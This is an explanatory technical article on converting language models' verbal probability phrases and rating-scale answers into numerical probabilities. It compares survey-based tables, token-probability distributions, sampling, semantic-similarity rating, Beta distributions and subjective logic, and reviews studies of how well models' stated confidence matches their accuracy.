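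*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand words for probability. "Very likely" averaged 84%, but the average for "common" ranged from 34% in one study to 71% in another. European rules for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of cases, but lay readers put it at about 10%, at least a hundred times the official rate.

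Publishing an official table helps only slightly if readers have to look up the ranges. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability the writers could have meant. They compared each person's range with the official one by dividing the overlap by the total span of the two. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 points out of 19, or 53%. The average was 32% when people saw only the phrases, and only slightly higher when the table was behind a link or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised the average to 66%.

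Some official tables are also hard to convert. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%. A developer who assumes that "likely" stops where "very likely" starts gets a midpoint of 78%, but the panel's range for "likely" runs to 100%, which gives a midpoint of 83%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers underestimate the panel's high probabilities and overestimate its low ones. A table built from readers' estimates will therefore be closer to 50% at both ends than the panel's definitions.

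### How models read the words

A developer can also ask a language model what number a phrase stands for, instead of using a table. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this with ten models, including GPT-4, in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They first showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought the claim was. The sentences covered 14 phrases and gave readers too little context to judge the claims for themselves. Seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than the average person did.

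The researchers then switched to claims that a reader could recognise as true or false, such as which city is the capital of Peru. Whether the claim was true should not have affected the numbers, since the question was still about the speaker's confidence. But the six best models gave numbers on average 7 points lower when the claim was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller shift. With 400 further claims from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed the same bias, with gaps of roughly 6 to 17 points.

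Those models are now old, and the size of the bias may well have changed. But when one model puts a number on another model's hedge, the number may still partly reflect the probability the first model would itself assign to the claim. A fixed table avoids this by giving "possible" the same value in every sentence.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, left out the claims and asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the probability from 0 to 100 that an event described only by a given phrase would happen. They asked ten times for each of 11 phrases and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did and agreed almost exactly with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models gave most of the other phrases somewhat higher probabilities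 than people did. The largest difference was again for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people.

Models gave higher numbers than people did to both positive words and negative words such as "unlikely". The paper's abstract describes a systematic upward bias for negative words, but the extra bias for those words averaged only 2.1 points. It was borderline significant, and not significant when the models had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive. The general upward shift also made the models more coherent than people. Their average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" summed to about 96, compared with 85 for people.

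Asking for explanations made most models more consistent across attempts, but occasionally led to strange mistakes. For example, GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely someone was to type the prompt.

The same study also measured how much information models lose when they convert a number into a phrase and back. The researchers gave each model a number, asked for the phrase that best described it, and then separately asked what number that phrase represented. On average, GPT-5.5's answers were 4.5 points from the original number, and Claude Opus 4.5's were 6.6 points away. Some loss is unavoidable, because a model uses far fewer phrases than there are numbers. But four of the smaller models had an average error above 25 points, which is what answering 50 every time would give, so a developer using them would do better to ignore the phrases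 than to have the model convert them back.

People can agree on what a phrase means without knowing how often a model is right when it uses the phrase. Duan and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to include phrases from a list in their answers. They then looked up each phrase in the human table and averaged the values when an answer contained several. AUROC was above chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. On science questions, GPT-4o's phrases separated right answers from wrong ones better than two standard measures of uncertainty, one computed from token probabilities and the other from comparing repeated answers. On grade-school mathematics, however, its AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than chance, so the phrases that people read as more confident tended to accompany wrong answers. A fixed table can therefore put phrases in the wrong order,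 whereas linear rescaling and midpoints preserve the order of numerical ratings.

### Neutral, strongly and no opinion

Agreement ratings are even harder to convert, most clearly at the middle of the scale. Linear rescaling and midpoints both convert "neutral" on a five-point scale to 0.5. That is right when the rating represents even chances, as it could for the statement "this fair coin will land heads." But a model might also choose "neutral" because it lacks information about the subject, or because its training discourages it from taking sides on a topic such as abortion. The system should react differently in each case, but the stored number is the same. Looking up information could settle an unfamiliar factual question, but it wouldn't improve the coin forecast or change a refusal to take sides.

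The probability that corresponds to complete ignorance depends on the question and is not always 0.5. A model with no idea which of four options is correct has a 25% chance of guessing right. If it has to guess the year a bridge opened, its chance may be closer to 1%. The table from Duan and colleagues gives "don't know" a value of 0.43 for every question, so a model that admitted it didn't know the year would be treated as fairly confident in its answer.

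The words around the middle are ambiguous as well. Bürkner and Vuorre analyse a survey question on whether the US government should fund stem-cell research, with options from "definitely not fund" through "probably fund" to "definitely fund". A word table might convert "probably" to 0.68, although the respondents were stating an attitude, not estimating a probability. The spacing between options is also doubtful. Bürkner and Vuorre point out that the step from "completely disagree" to "moderately disagree" may be much smaller in a person's mind than the step from "moderately disagree" to "moderately agree".

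Even for a plain fact, how strongly someone agrees with a statement may differ from how probable they think it is. Someone who is certain that the Sydney Harbour Bridge is very large may only "agree" that it is "fairly large", because the statement understates its size. Linear rescaling would record that certainty as 0.75. Rewording the statement could raise the rating without changing what the person believes.

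A developer who wants probabilities for factual statements can avoid much of this by asking how likely each statement is to be true, and by offering "no opinion" and "prefer not to answer" as separate options. The software should store those two replies as missing values. Kent similarly gave "possible" no number, because he kept the word for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate.

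## Representing a rating as a distribution

A fixed number records which rating the model gave, but not how close the model came to giving a different one. Suppose a model rates its confidence in two answers from 1 to 5. For the first answer, the token "4" has a probability of 0.45, "5" has 0.40, "3" has 0.10 and "2" has 0.05. For the second, "4" again has 0.45, but "3" has 0.40, "2" has 0.10 and "5" has 0.05. The most likely rating is 4 both times, so linear rescaling gives 0.75 for both answers. Averaging all the rescaled ratings, weighted by their probabilities, gives 0.80 for the first answer and 0.61 for the second.

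Developers can get a distribution in several ways. The probabilities in it mean different things depending on the method.

### Reading every point on the scale

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses a weighted average of this kind to track opinions in simulated social networks of models. Each model reads a policy statement and seven options, from A ("strongly disagree") through D ("neutral") to G ("strongly agree"). The software reads the token probabilities of the seven letters, divides each by their total so that they sum to 1, and computes

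b = (1/6) × Σ k·p_k

where k runs from 0 for A to 6 for G, and p_k is the probability of option k. This is linear rescaling applied to all seven options at once, so it still assumes equal steps.

Very different distributions can also have the same average. If a model always answers "neutral", all the probability is on D and b is 3/6, or 0.5. If it strongly agrees half the time and strongly disagrees the other half, the probability is split evenly between A and G, and b is (0 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.5)/6, which is also 0.5. The simulation's log keeps all seven probabilities alongside the average, so these cases can be told apart later.

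Entropy, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, can summarise the spread. It is 0 when all the probability is on D and 1 when it is split evenly between A and G. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, had models classify text on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 9, and found that entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous items than for easy ones. But entropy ignores the order of the options, so an even split between the neighbouring options D and E also has an entropy of 1. The standard deviation of b distinguishes the two splits (0.50 for A and G, 0.08 for D and E), but computing it again assumes equal steps between options.

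Whichever summary a system uses, p_k is the chance that the model gives rating k, not the chance that the statement is true. A model that has learned a common misconception may put 0.97 on "strongly agree" for a false statement. A model that puts 0.97 on a confidence rating of 3 out of 5 will almost always report only moderate confidence. An appendix to *Belief Cascades* calls b a "calibrated belief", but the paper's statements include "Voting should be mandatory in national elections", which has no outcome to calibrate against. Where outcomes exist, a developer can use them to fit a correction.

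The mean of a rating distribution is often more useful than the most likely rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when models grade other models' work, the mean of the grade distribution consistently does better than the most likely grade. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains that very different distributions can have the same most likely grade, so using only that grade creates ties and inconsistencies.

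Asking the model to reason before grading reduces this advantage. The reasoning often leaves nearly all the probability on one grade, so the mean and the most likely grade are almost the same. Removing the reasoning often improved the grading, in one case by 6.5 percentage points when the researchers used the mean. Kumaran notes that in reasoning models, measures based on token probabilities are less directly tied to the evidence for the answer. If the written reasoning has already concluded "4", the probabilities at the final token show little of any earlier uncertainty.

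A rating can begin with several tokens, such as "4", "four" or a 4 with a space before it, and Katz warns that the probability gets split among such variants. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) deals with this for yes-or-no verdicts by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that count as each verdict before dividing by the total, as Hofweber and colleagues propose for credences. It also examines a commercial service that reports only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely rating may be missing.

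Dividing each letter's probability by the total discards the total, even when it is correct. For example, the letters A to G might have a combined probability of only 0.30 because the model was more likely to start a refusal. After division they sum to 1, just as they would if the model had been almost certain to pick a letter. Storing the total as one extra number preserves the difference.

### Asking several times

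If a service doesn't report token probabilities, software can ask for the same rating many times and count the replies. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, had models repeatedly grade their own long answers from 0 to 5, and used the share of each grade as its probability:

P(s) = (number of times the model gave grade s) / N

Here N is the number of attempts. A long answer can be partly right, so a grade of 4 means the answer is about 80% correct, and P(4) is the model's confidence in that level of correctness. Huang and colleagues compared these distributions with an evaluator's grades on four tasks, averaging over five models. The correlation between expected and actual grades was higher than with a simpler self-evaluation baseline on all four tasks, but it never exceeded 0.27. Calibration improved on summaries, where a version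 of ECE adapted to several grades fell from 0.785 to 0.152, but worsened on questions whose answers are lists, where it rose from 0.252 to 0.428.

When a model gives a one-token rating without reasoning, replies sampled at the standard setting are random draws from the token probabilities, so counting them only gives a noisier version of the same distribution. With ten attempts, a share of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16. Huang and colleagues prefer sampling because they consider it a more authentic reflection of the model's internal distribution than token probabilities, but this is doubtful for such ratings. Sampling has a clearer advantage when the model reasons first, because each attempt can follow different reasoning to a different rating, and the token probabilities from a single attempt don't show this variation.

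The shares also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's replies are. At temperature T, the chance of each token is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. If three ratings have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives the most likely rating. A developer can therefore make the model look more certain by lowering the temperature, without changing what the model has learned.

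*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) compared several of these methods on two sets of questions whose answer options combine claims with "and" or "or". Token probabilities from a multiple-choice format that paired each claim with its negation gave the best overall results on both sets, ahead of repeated sampling and ratings from 0 to 10. The tests used small Llama models, so the ranking may differ for larger models.

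### Comparing a reply with anchor sentences

A model can also answer in its own words, which other software then converts into a rating. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) develops this method, called semantic-similarity rating, for market research. In the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played consumers of a given age, income and so on, and were shown a product and asked how likely they were to buy it. When the models had to answer with a number from 1 to 5, they mostly chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas real consumers mostly chose 4 or 5.

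With semantic-similarity rating, the model instead writes a short reply such as "I'd probably buy it." An embedding model converts the reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five anchor sentences, one for each point on the scale, from "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it" to "It's very likely that I'd buy it." The software measures the similarity γ between the reply and each anchor by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It then subtracts the lowest similarity from all five and divides by the new total:

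p(r) = (γ_r − γ_min) / Σ (γ_s − γ_min)

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.70. Subtracting the lowest similarity from each gives 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10, and dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of 0, 0.07, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.33. Without the subtraction, all five probabilities would be between 0.18 and 0.22, because sentences about buying a product have similar vectors even when their meanings are opposite. But the subtraction always gives the rating with the lowest similarity a probability of zero. Maier and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the results from six sets of anchors.

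The method was tested against 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 human responses. The table compares it with direct ratings and with ratings the same model produces by converting its own written reply to a number. Similarity of distributions is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares of human and simulated ratings. Ranking of products is the correlation between human and simulated average ratings, as a percentage of the correlation between two random halves of the human sample.

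| Method | Similarity of distributions (GPT-4o / Gemini) | Ranking of products (GPT-4o / Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.26 / 0.39 | 82% / 80% |
| Model rates its own reply | 0.72 / 0.59 | 85% / 92% |
| Semantic similarity | 0.88 / 0.80 | 90% / 91% |

The distributions improved greatly, but the evidence for better rankings is weaker. When GPT-4o saw a text description of each product instead of an image, direct ratings ranked the products better than semantic similarity did (90% versus 83%). The researchers also adjusted the anchors by hand for these 57 surveys, so the results may be worse on new ones.

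A realistic distribution can also contain very little information. When the researchers left out the consumers' personal details, the similarity between Gemini's distributions and the human ones rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but its ranking score fell from 91% to 16%. All the products had similar human ratings, averaging about 4, so a model that gave every product the same high ratings could match the distributions without distinguishing good products from bad ones.

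For a single reply, asking a language model for the rating seems more accurate than using semantic similarity. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested both on 69 replies with a known intended rating. Claude recovered the exact rating in 87% of cases and GPT-4o in 83%, compared with 65% to 67% for semantic similarity, or 77% with a different embedding model. Anchor sentences that sounded like real customers beat formal survey language by 29 percentage points.

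Vera Pichardo's version rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1, then converts them to probabilities using a formula with its own temperature setting. For a reply beginning "Maybe. It depends", the rescaled similarity was 1.00 for a rating of 3 and 0.31 for a rating of 1. He recommends settings of 0.20 and 0.15, which make 3 about 32 times and 99 times as probable as 1, respectively. At a setting of 1, it would be only twice as probable. The spread of the distribution is therefore a poor measure of the model's uncertainty unless someone has checked the setting against data. Consumer surveys provide such data for purchase ratings, but there is no equivalent survey for a model's belief in a single claim.

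### Certainty phrases as distributions

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) represents a phrase such as "likely" as a distribution over probabilities, whereas the distributions described so far are over ratings. This keeps the range of meanings that is lost when a fixed table assigns each phrase a single probability.

They use Beta distributions, which are curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and the curve gets narrower as α + β grows. To fit one to a survey, they choose the parameters that reproduce the mean m and variance v of people's answers:

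α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1, and α = m(α + β)

For example, if people's answers for "likely" average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15, then α + β is 8.3, α is 5.8 and β is 2.5. Wang and colleagues fitted curves this way to separate surveys of 142 radiologists and 123 people, mostly undergraduates, who answered on social media.

The width of such a curve shows how much people differ in their understanding of the phrase, not how often a model is right when using it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which fits Beta distributions to whole replies, explicitly treats a narrow curve as agreement among readers.

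Measuring calibration also works differently. Ordinary ECE puts each answer into one group, but a phrase's curve covers several groups, so Wang and colleagues divide each answer among them. If 30% of the curve for "likely" lies between 0.6 and 0.7, an answer marked "likely" counts as 0.3 of an answer in that group. The accuracy of group m is then

acc(m) = Σ w_nm·z_n / Σ w_nm

where w_nm is the share of answer n's curve that lies in the group, and z_n is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary ECE.

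This measure penalises a phrase for being vague, even when its average is exactly right. Suppose a model marks every answer "maybe", represented by Beta(2, 2) with a mean of 0.5, and exactly half its answers are correct. Accuracy is then 0.5 in every group, including the groups near 0.2 and 0.8, so ECE is about 0.19. Storing 0.5 for every answer would give an ECE of zero. The measure's values therefore aren't comparable with ordinary ECE.

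Wang and colleagues applied the method to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, treating the more detailed CT scan as the correct answer. Radiologists tended to be underconfident with weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident with strong ones such as "likely". The pattern varied by doctor and disease, so a single curve for each phrase would not be calibrated for all of them.

They also tested language models on science questions and on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, having the model choose from 12 phrases instead of stating a probability reduced ECE from 0.52 to 0.22 for GPT-4o and from 0.42 to 0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But for this comparison the researchers replaced each phrase's curve with its mean, so the improvement came from using phrases with suitable values, and a fixed table of those values would have done equally well.

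In all six combinations of three models and two question sets, phrases and curves that GPT-4o had proposed in advance gave a lower ECE than those from the social media survey. They also did better than letting the model invent a new curve for each answer. GPT-4o's phrases differed from the survey's, so it is unclear whether the phrases or the curves lowered the ECE. People's curves may suit models poorly in any case, since Petridis and colleagues found that models give most phrases higher probabilities than people do.

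### Ignorance and disbelief

A distribution over probabilities can separate two states that a stored 0.5 combines. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in 49 of 98 tosses and someone who knows nothing about a claim may both say 0.5. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) uses a prompt that defines 0.5 as "maximally uncertain or evenly balanced", which covers both states. With a Beta distribution, the first person's belief could be Beta(50, 50), a narrow peak around 0.5, and the second's could be Beta(1, 1), which is flat from 0 to 1.

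Beta(50, 50) and Beta(1, 1) both give the claim a 50% chance, so they are equivalent if a system has to act at once. They respond differently to new evidence. Each relevant observation that supports the claim adds 1 to α, the first parameter, so three of them move the mean of Beta(50, 50) from 0.50 to 0.51 and the mean of Beta(1, 1) from 0.50 to 0.80. A system that stores the width of the distribution can therefore identify when looking something up is likely to change its estimate.

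*AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that searches for surprising scientific hypotheses, gets this width by asking a model about a hypothesis repeatedly and letting it reply "cannot comment". In a simplified version with 30 replies, 15 for and 15 against would turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(16, 16), with a standard deviation of 0.09. If one reply were for, one against and 28 "cannot comment", the result would be Beta(2, 2), with a standard deviation of 0.22. But replies from the same model aren't independent evidence. Asking 300 times instead of 30 would make the curve much narrower, even though the model would have no more information about the hypothesis.

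Subjective logic, a theory developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, gives ignorance its own number. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which sum to 1, and a base rate a, the probability of the claim before any evidence. *Robust Partial-Label Learning by Leveraging Class Activation Values* (2025) sets out how to calculate these from evidence. With two possible outcomes, r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, the formulas are

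b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The 2 is a prior weight, and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that a larger weight makes uncertainty fall more slowly as evidence accumulates. To get a single probability, one divides the uncertainty according to the base rate, as *PaTAS* (2025) does in a system for assessing trust in neural networks:

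P = b + a·u

*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) gives the conversion to a Beta distribution, which for two outcomes is α = 2b/u + 2a and β = 2d/u + 2(1 − a). With a base rate of 0.5, the results are:

| Evidence for / against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Beta(1, 1) |
| 9 / 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Beta(10, 10) |
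| 0 / 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Beta(1, 9) |

Belief in the claim is zero in both the first and last rows, but only the last row shows disbelief. The base rate also avoids giving "don't know" the same number for every question. When a model has no information, u is 1 and the probability equals the base rate, which the developer can set separately for each question.

A single rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't show whether the model has balanced evidence or none. A developer could instead ask for separate ratings of the evidence for and against a claim. Ratings of 2 and 1 out of 10 could become a belief of 0.2 and a disbelief of 0.1, with the remaining 0.7 as uncertainty. But models may give ratings that add up to more than 10, and developers still need to check the resulting numbers against outcomes, as with any other score.

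Some language model systems use subjective logic, though not necessarily to represent beliefs about claims. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), where several models debate a question, the belief masses describe how much each model tends to consult each of the others, and the uncertainty describes its doubt about their credibility. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) doesn't use subjective logic, but it represents beliefs about statements in a similar form. It asks models whether a statement is "correct", "incorrect" or "neither", takes the token probabilities of the first two options, and assigns the remainder to "neither". The three numbers sum to 1, like belief, disbelief and uncertainty, but the remainder also includes any probability that the model would write something else.

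Another approach is to keep a set of plausible distributions, called a credal set, as *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) does. For a yes-or-no claim, this could mean storing a probability range, such as 0.3 to 0.7 when the evidence is scarce and 0.49 to 0.51 when it is plentiful and balanced.

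## Whether ratings match how often the model is right

All these conversion methods assume that the model is more likely to be right when it gives a higher rating. This is true in most tests, but the link is often weak, and the ratings usually overstate how often the model is right. The size of this gap depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

### Easy and hard questions

Kumaran asked four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, to rate their confidence in their answers using ten labelled classes. He converted each class to the midpoint of its range, so "Almost certain" counted as 0.95. The table compares results on MMLU-Pro, exam questions that are fairly easy for these models, and Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions that they mostly get wrong.

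| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 0.011 | 0.68 | 32% | 0.476 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 87% | 0.052 | 0.69 | 9% | 0.674 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 0.110 | 0.58 | 20% | 0.665 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86% | 0.052 | 0.78 | 7% | 0.431 | 0.59 |

Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU-Pro is almost perfect, but answering "Almost certain" to every question would have given about the same figure. On Humanity's Last Exam, its accuracy was 62 percentage points lower, but its ratings fell much less. Assuming the ratings on that test were too high at every level, they still averaged about 0.79.

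AUROC changed less than calibration did. It fell from 0.68 to 0.62 for Gemini and rose slightly for Kimi, although GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 0.78 to 0.59. The ratings were still somewhat informative about which answers were correct, but no single mapping from ratings to probabilities could be accurate for both sets of questions. A mapping fitted on MMLU-Pro would give probabilities far too high for the harder questions.

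The four models that Kumaran tested without written reasoning usually gave ratings far from their actual accuracy, even on ordinary questions. Their ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.41 with the ten classes and from 0.18 to 0.50 with ratings from 0 to 100. GPT-4o had the highest ECE, 0.504 on the 0–100 scale, on MMLU-Pro, where it answered 32% of the questions correctly.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy in 12 models of different sizes. The gap between the two shrank as models got larger on standard tasks, but on hard tasks it stayed large even for the biggest models.

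### Ratings and token probabilities

A developer can use the probability the model gave its answer instead of asking for a rating. Kumaran compared the two methods on the four models without written reasoning. These models picked one of four options on factual questions from SimpleQA and one of ten on MMLU-Pro. The score was the token probability of the chosen option, corrected by recalculating it at a higher temperature T, which spreads the probability more evenly.

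Kumaran fitted the temperature T on separate questions with known answers and got values from 3.4 to 7.8. Values that high mean the raw probabilities were extremely overconfident. At Gemma 3's temperature of 5.1, for example, a raw probability of 0.99 shrinks to about 0.50 if the other three options share the remaining 0.01 equally.

The corrected token probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones better than either kind of rating in all eight combinations of model and question set, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for the ratings. Their ECE was also much lower, at 0.02 to 0.07, but that comparison is unfair because Kumaran used known outcomes to correct the token probabilities and did not correct the ratings.

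The AUROC comparison is fairer, but not perfectly fair. With more than two options, changing the temperature can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, so the fitting may have helped a little. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA questions, Kumaran reports an AUROC of 0.74, while *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports 0.90 with the same fitted temperature. The two papers may have calculated AUROC differently.

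Tian and colleagues (2023) found that, in models trained with human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, cite this as an advantage of stated confidence, and the finding helped make asking the model a standard method. Kumaran's results seem to conflict with it but need not, because it is about calibration, and the high fitted temperatures show that token probabilities can order answers well while being badly calibrated.

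The comparison is much closer for reasoning models. Kumaran had token probabilities for seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and the ratings had the higher AUROC in four. The largest difference was for Qwen on MMLU-Pro, where the AUROC was 0.70 for ratings and 0.54 for token probabilities. Gemini's token probabilities did better on the two easier question sets, and its ratings did better on the two harder ones.

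One reason may be that it is hard to know where in a model's reasoning to measure its uncertainty. For SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut the written reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked for the model's current answer and recorded the probabilities of the options. By then the model had often settled on an answer, so nearly all the probability was on one option. On SuperGPQA, a harder set, the models had often not settled by that point, so Kumaran had to wait until the reasoning was complete. A rating avoids this problem because the model gives it with its full reasoning in context.

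### Small and strong models

A third method combines the other two. The software asks the model whether its answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as Hofweber and colleagues propose for credences. Kapikiran and colleagues tested this and eight other scoring methods on five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to GPT-4.1.

On general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA, the yes-or-no method had an AUROC of 0.71 for GPT-4.1. The probability of the whole answer text had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance. A long answer collects many small uncertainties about wording, so its total probability can be low even if the facts are right. Correcting for length helped, and on medical exam questions the corrected score beat the yes-or-no method, 0.67 to 0.64. (The methods did not always score the same answers, so small differences between them mean little.)

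The small model held up surprisingly well:

| Questions | GPT-4.1 accuracy | AUROC | Ministral 3 accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 65% | 0.71 | 36% | 0.57 |
| MMLU | 56% | 0.62 | 35% | 0.67 |
| Medical exams | 42% | 0.64 | 20% | 0.65 |

Ministral was right about half as often as GPT-4.1 but separated its correct answers from its wrong ones about as well on two of the three sets. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't need to be highly capable to assess its own answers. A small model that is often wrong can still be useful if it can identify its better answers.

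These AUROC scores warrant caution for two reasons. First, AUROC compares each model's correct answers with its own wrong ones, so the score depends on which questions the model got wrong. Ministral fails on many questions that GPT-4.1 gets right, and some of those failures may be easy to spot, which would raise its score. Second, the scores come from token probabilities, and a small model's typed ratings may be much worse. For example, Gemma3-1B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.516 in Shen's study.

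Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models give ratings that better separate right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran tested Qwen 3 235B with and without written reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning raised its accuracy from 44% to 87% and the AUROC of its ratings from 0.65 to 0.69. On SimpleQA, its accuracy rose from 65% to 81%, but AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.54. The highest AUROC for any reasoning model was 0.78, for GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Pro, well above the highest for class ratings without reasoning, 0.65. But Kimi K2 reached only 0.58 on the same questions, lower than all four models that didn't reason.

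Reasoning improved calibration more reliably, cutting Qwen's ECE from 0.31 to 0.05 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.27 to 0.14 on SimpleQA. Much of this improvement probably came from the model getting more answers right, which brought its accuracy closer to its already high ratings.

### Rating effort instead of confidence

Confidence may not be the best thing to ask a model to rate. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave 38 tasks to their 12 models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks covered eight areas, ranging from coding to understanding people. After each task, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: its confidence, effort, understanding, ability, self-esteem, how pleasant the task was, and how relevant it was to the model's goals. The prompt didn't define any of these. The researchers reversed the effort ratings so that less effort counted as a better sign.

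Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Using the best of the seven ratings instead of confidence raised AUROC on standard tasks by 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On hard tasks the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These average gains are somewhat inflated, because choosing the best rating after seeing the results can never produce a loss. But effort was most often the best rating, and adding it to confidence improved predictions more than adding any other single rating. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance contributed almost nothing on their own.

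Better prompts for confidence narrowed the gap. On a subset of the tasks, GPT's ability ratings had an AUROC of 0.89. Its confidence ratings reached 0.88 when the prompt asked it to rate each step of its work, and 0.89 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a confidence for each. For Qwen and LLaMA, effort ratings had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83, well above the confidence ratings from any prompt.

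The best rating to use also depended on the task. Effort ratings worked best for most kinds of reasoning, while confidence and ability ratings were more often best for tasks that mainly required recalling facts. This is plausible because a model can recall a wrong date with as little effort as a right one.

Effort also had the lowest calibration error, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

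Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between score and accuracy in each group of answers. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies are from overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty is acc × (1 − acc), where acc is overall accuracy, so it depends only on how often the model is right. In the ten-answer example from the first section, storing 1.00 for a 5 and 0.75 for a 4 gives a Brier score of 0.081 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.281.

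Averaged over the models, effort had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution. The resolution is the more convincing advantage, because a fitted mapping could remove most of the calibration error from any of the seven ratings but could not add resolution. A model that rates its effort at 3 out of 10 has not estimated its chance of being correct, and the researchers chose to treat the reversed rating as a probability. They attribute the low calibration error of the pleasantness ratings to those ratings staying close to the average, and something similar may have lowered the error for effort.

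The researchers then tested whether thinking about effort helps a model decide when to abstain. They used only the hard tasks and required the model to reflect before answering. The table gives each model's accuracy on the questions it answered. The number in brackets is the F1 score (1 is perfect), which combines the share of abstentions where the model would have been wrong with the share of would-be wrong answers it withheld.

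| Instruction | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 28.2% | 38.2% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Abstain if you like | 32.2% (0.32) | 44.4% (0.42) | 44.8% (0.39) | 52.5% (0.04) |
| Reflect on confidence | 35.2% (0.49) | 45.7% (0.47) | 45.6% (0.42) | 52.8% (0.06) |
| Reflect on effort | 39.4% (0.59) | 46.9% (0.55) | 45.7% (0.43) | 53.0% (0.07) |
| Reflect on ability | 37.4% (0.56) | 46.2% (0.48) | 43.5% (0.42) | 52.8% (0.05) |
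| Reflect on all three | 41.5% (0.58) | 53.4% (0.48) | 45.8% (0.43) | 53.2% (0.05) |

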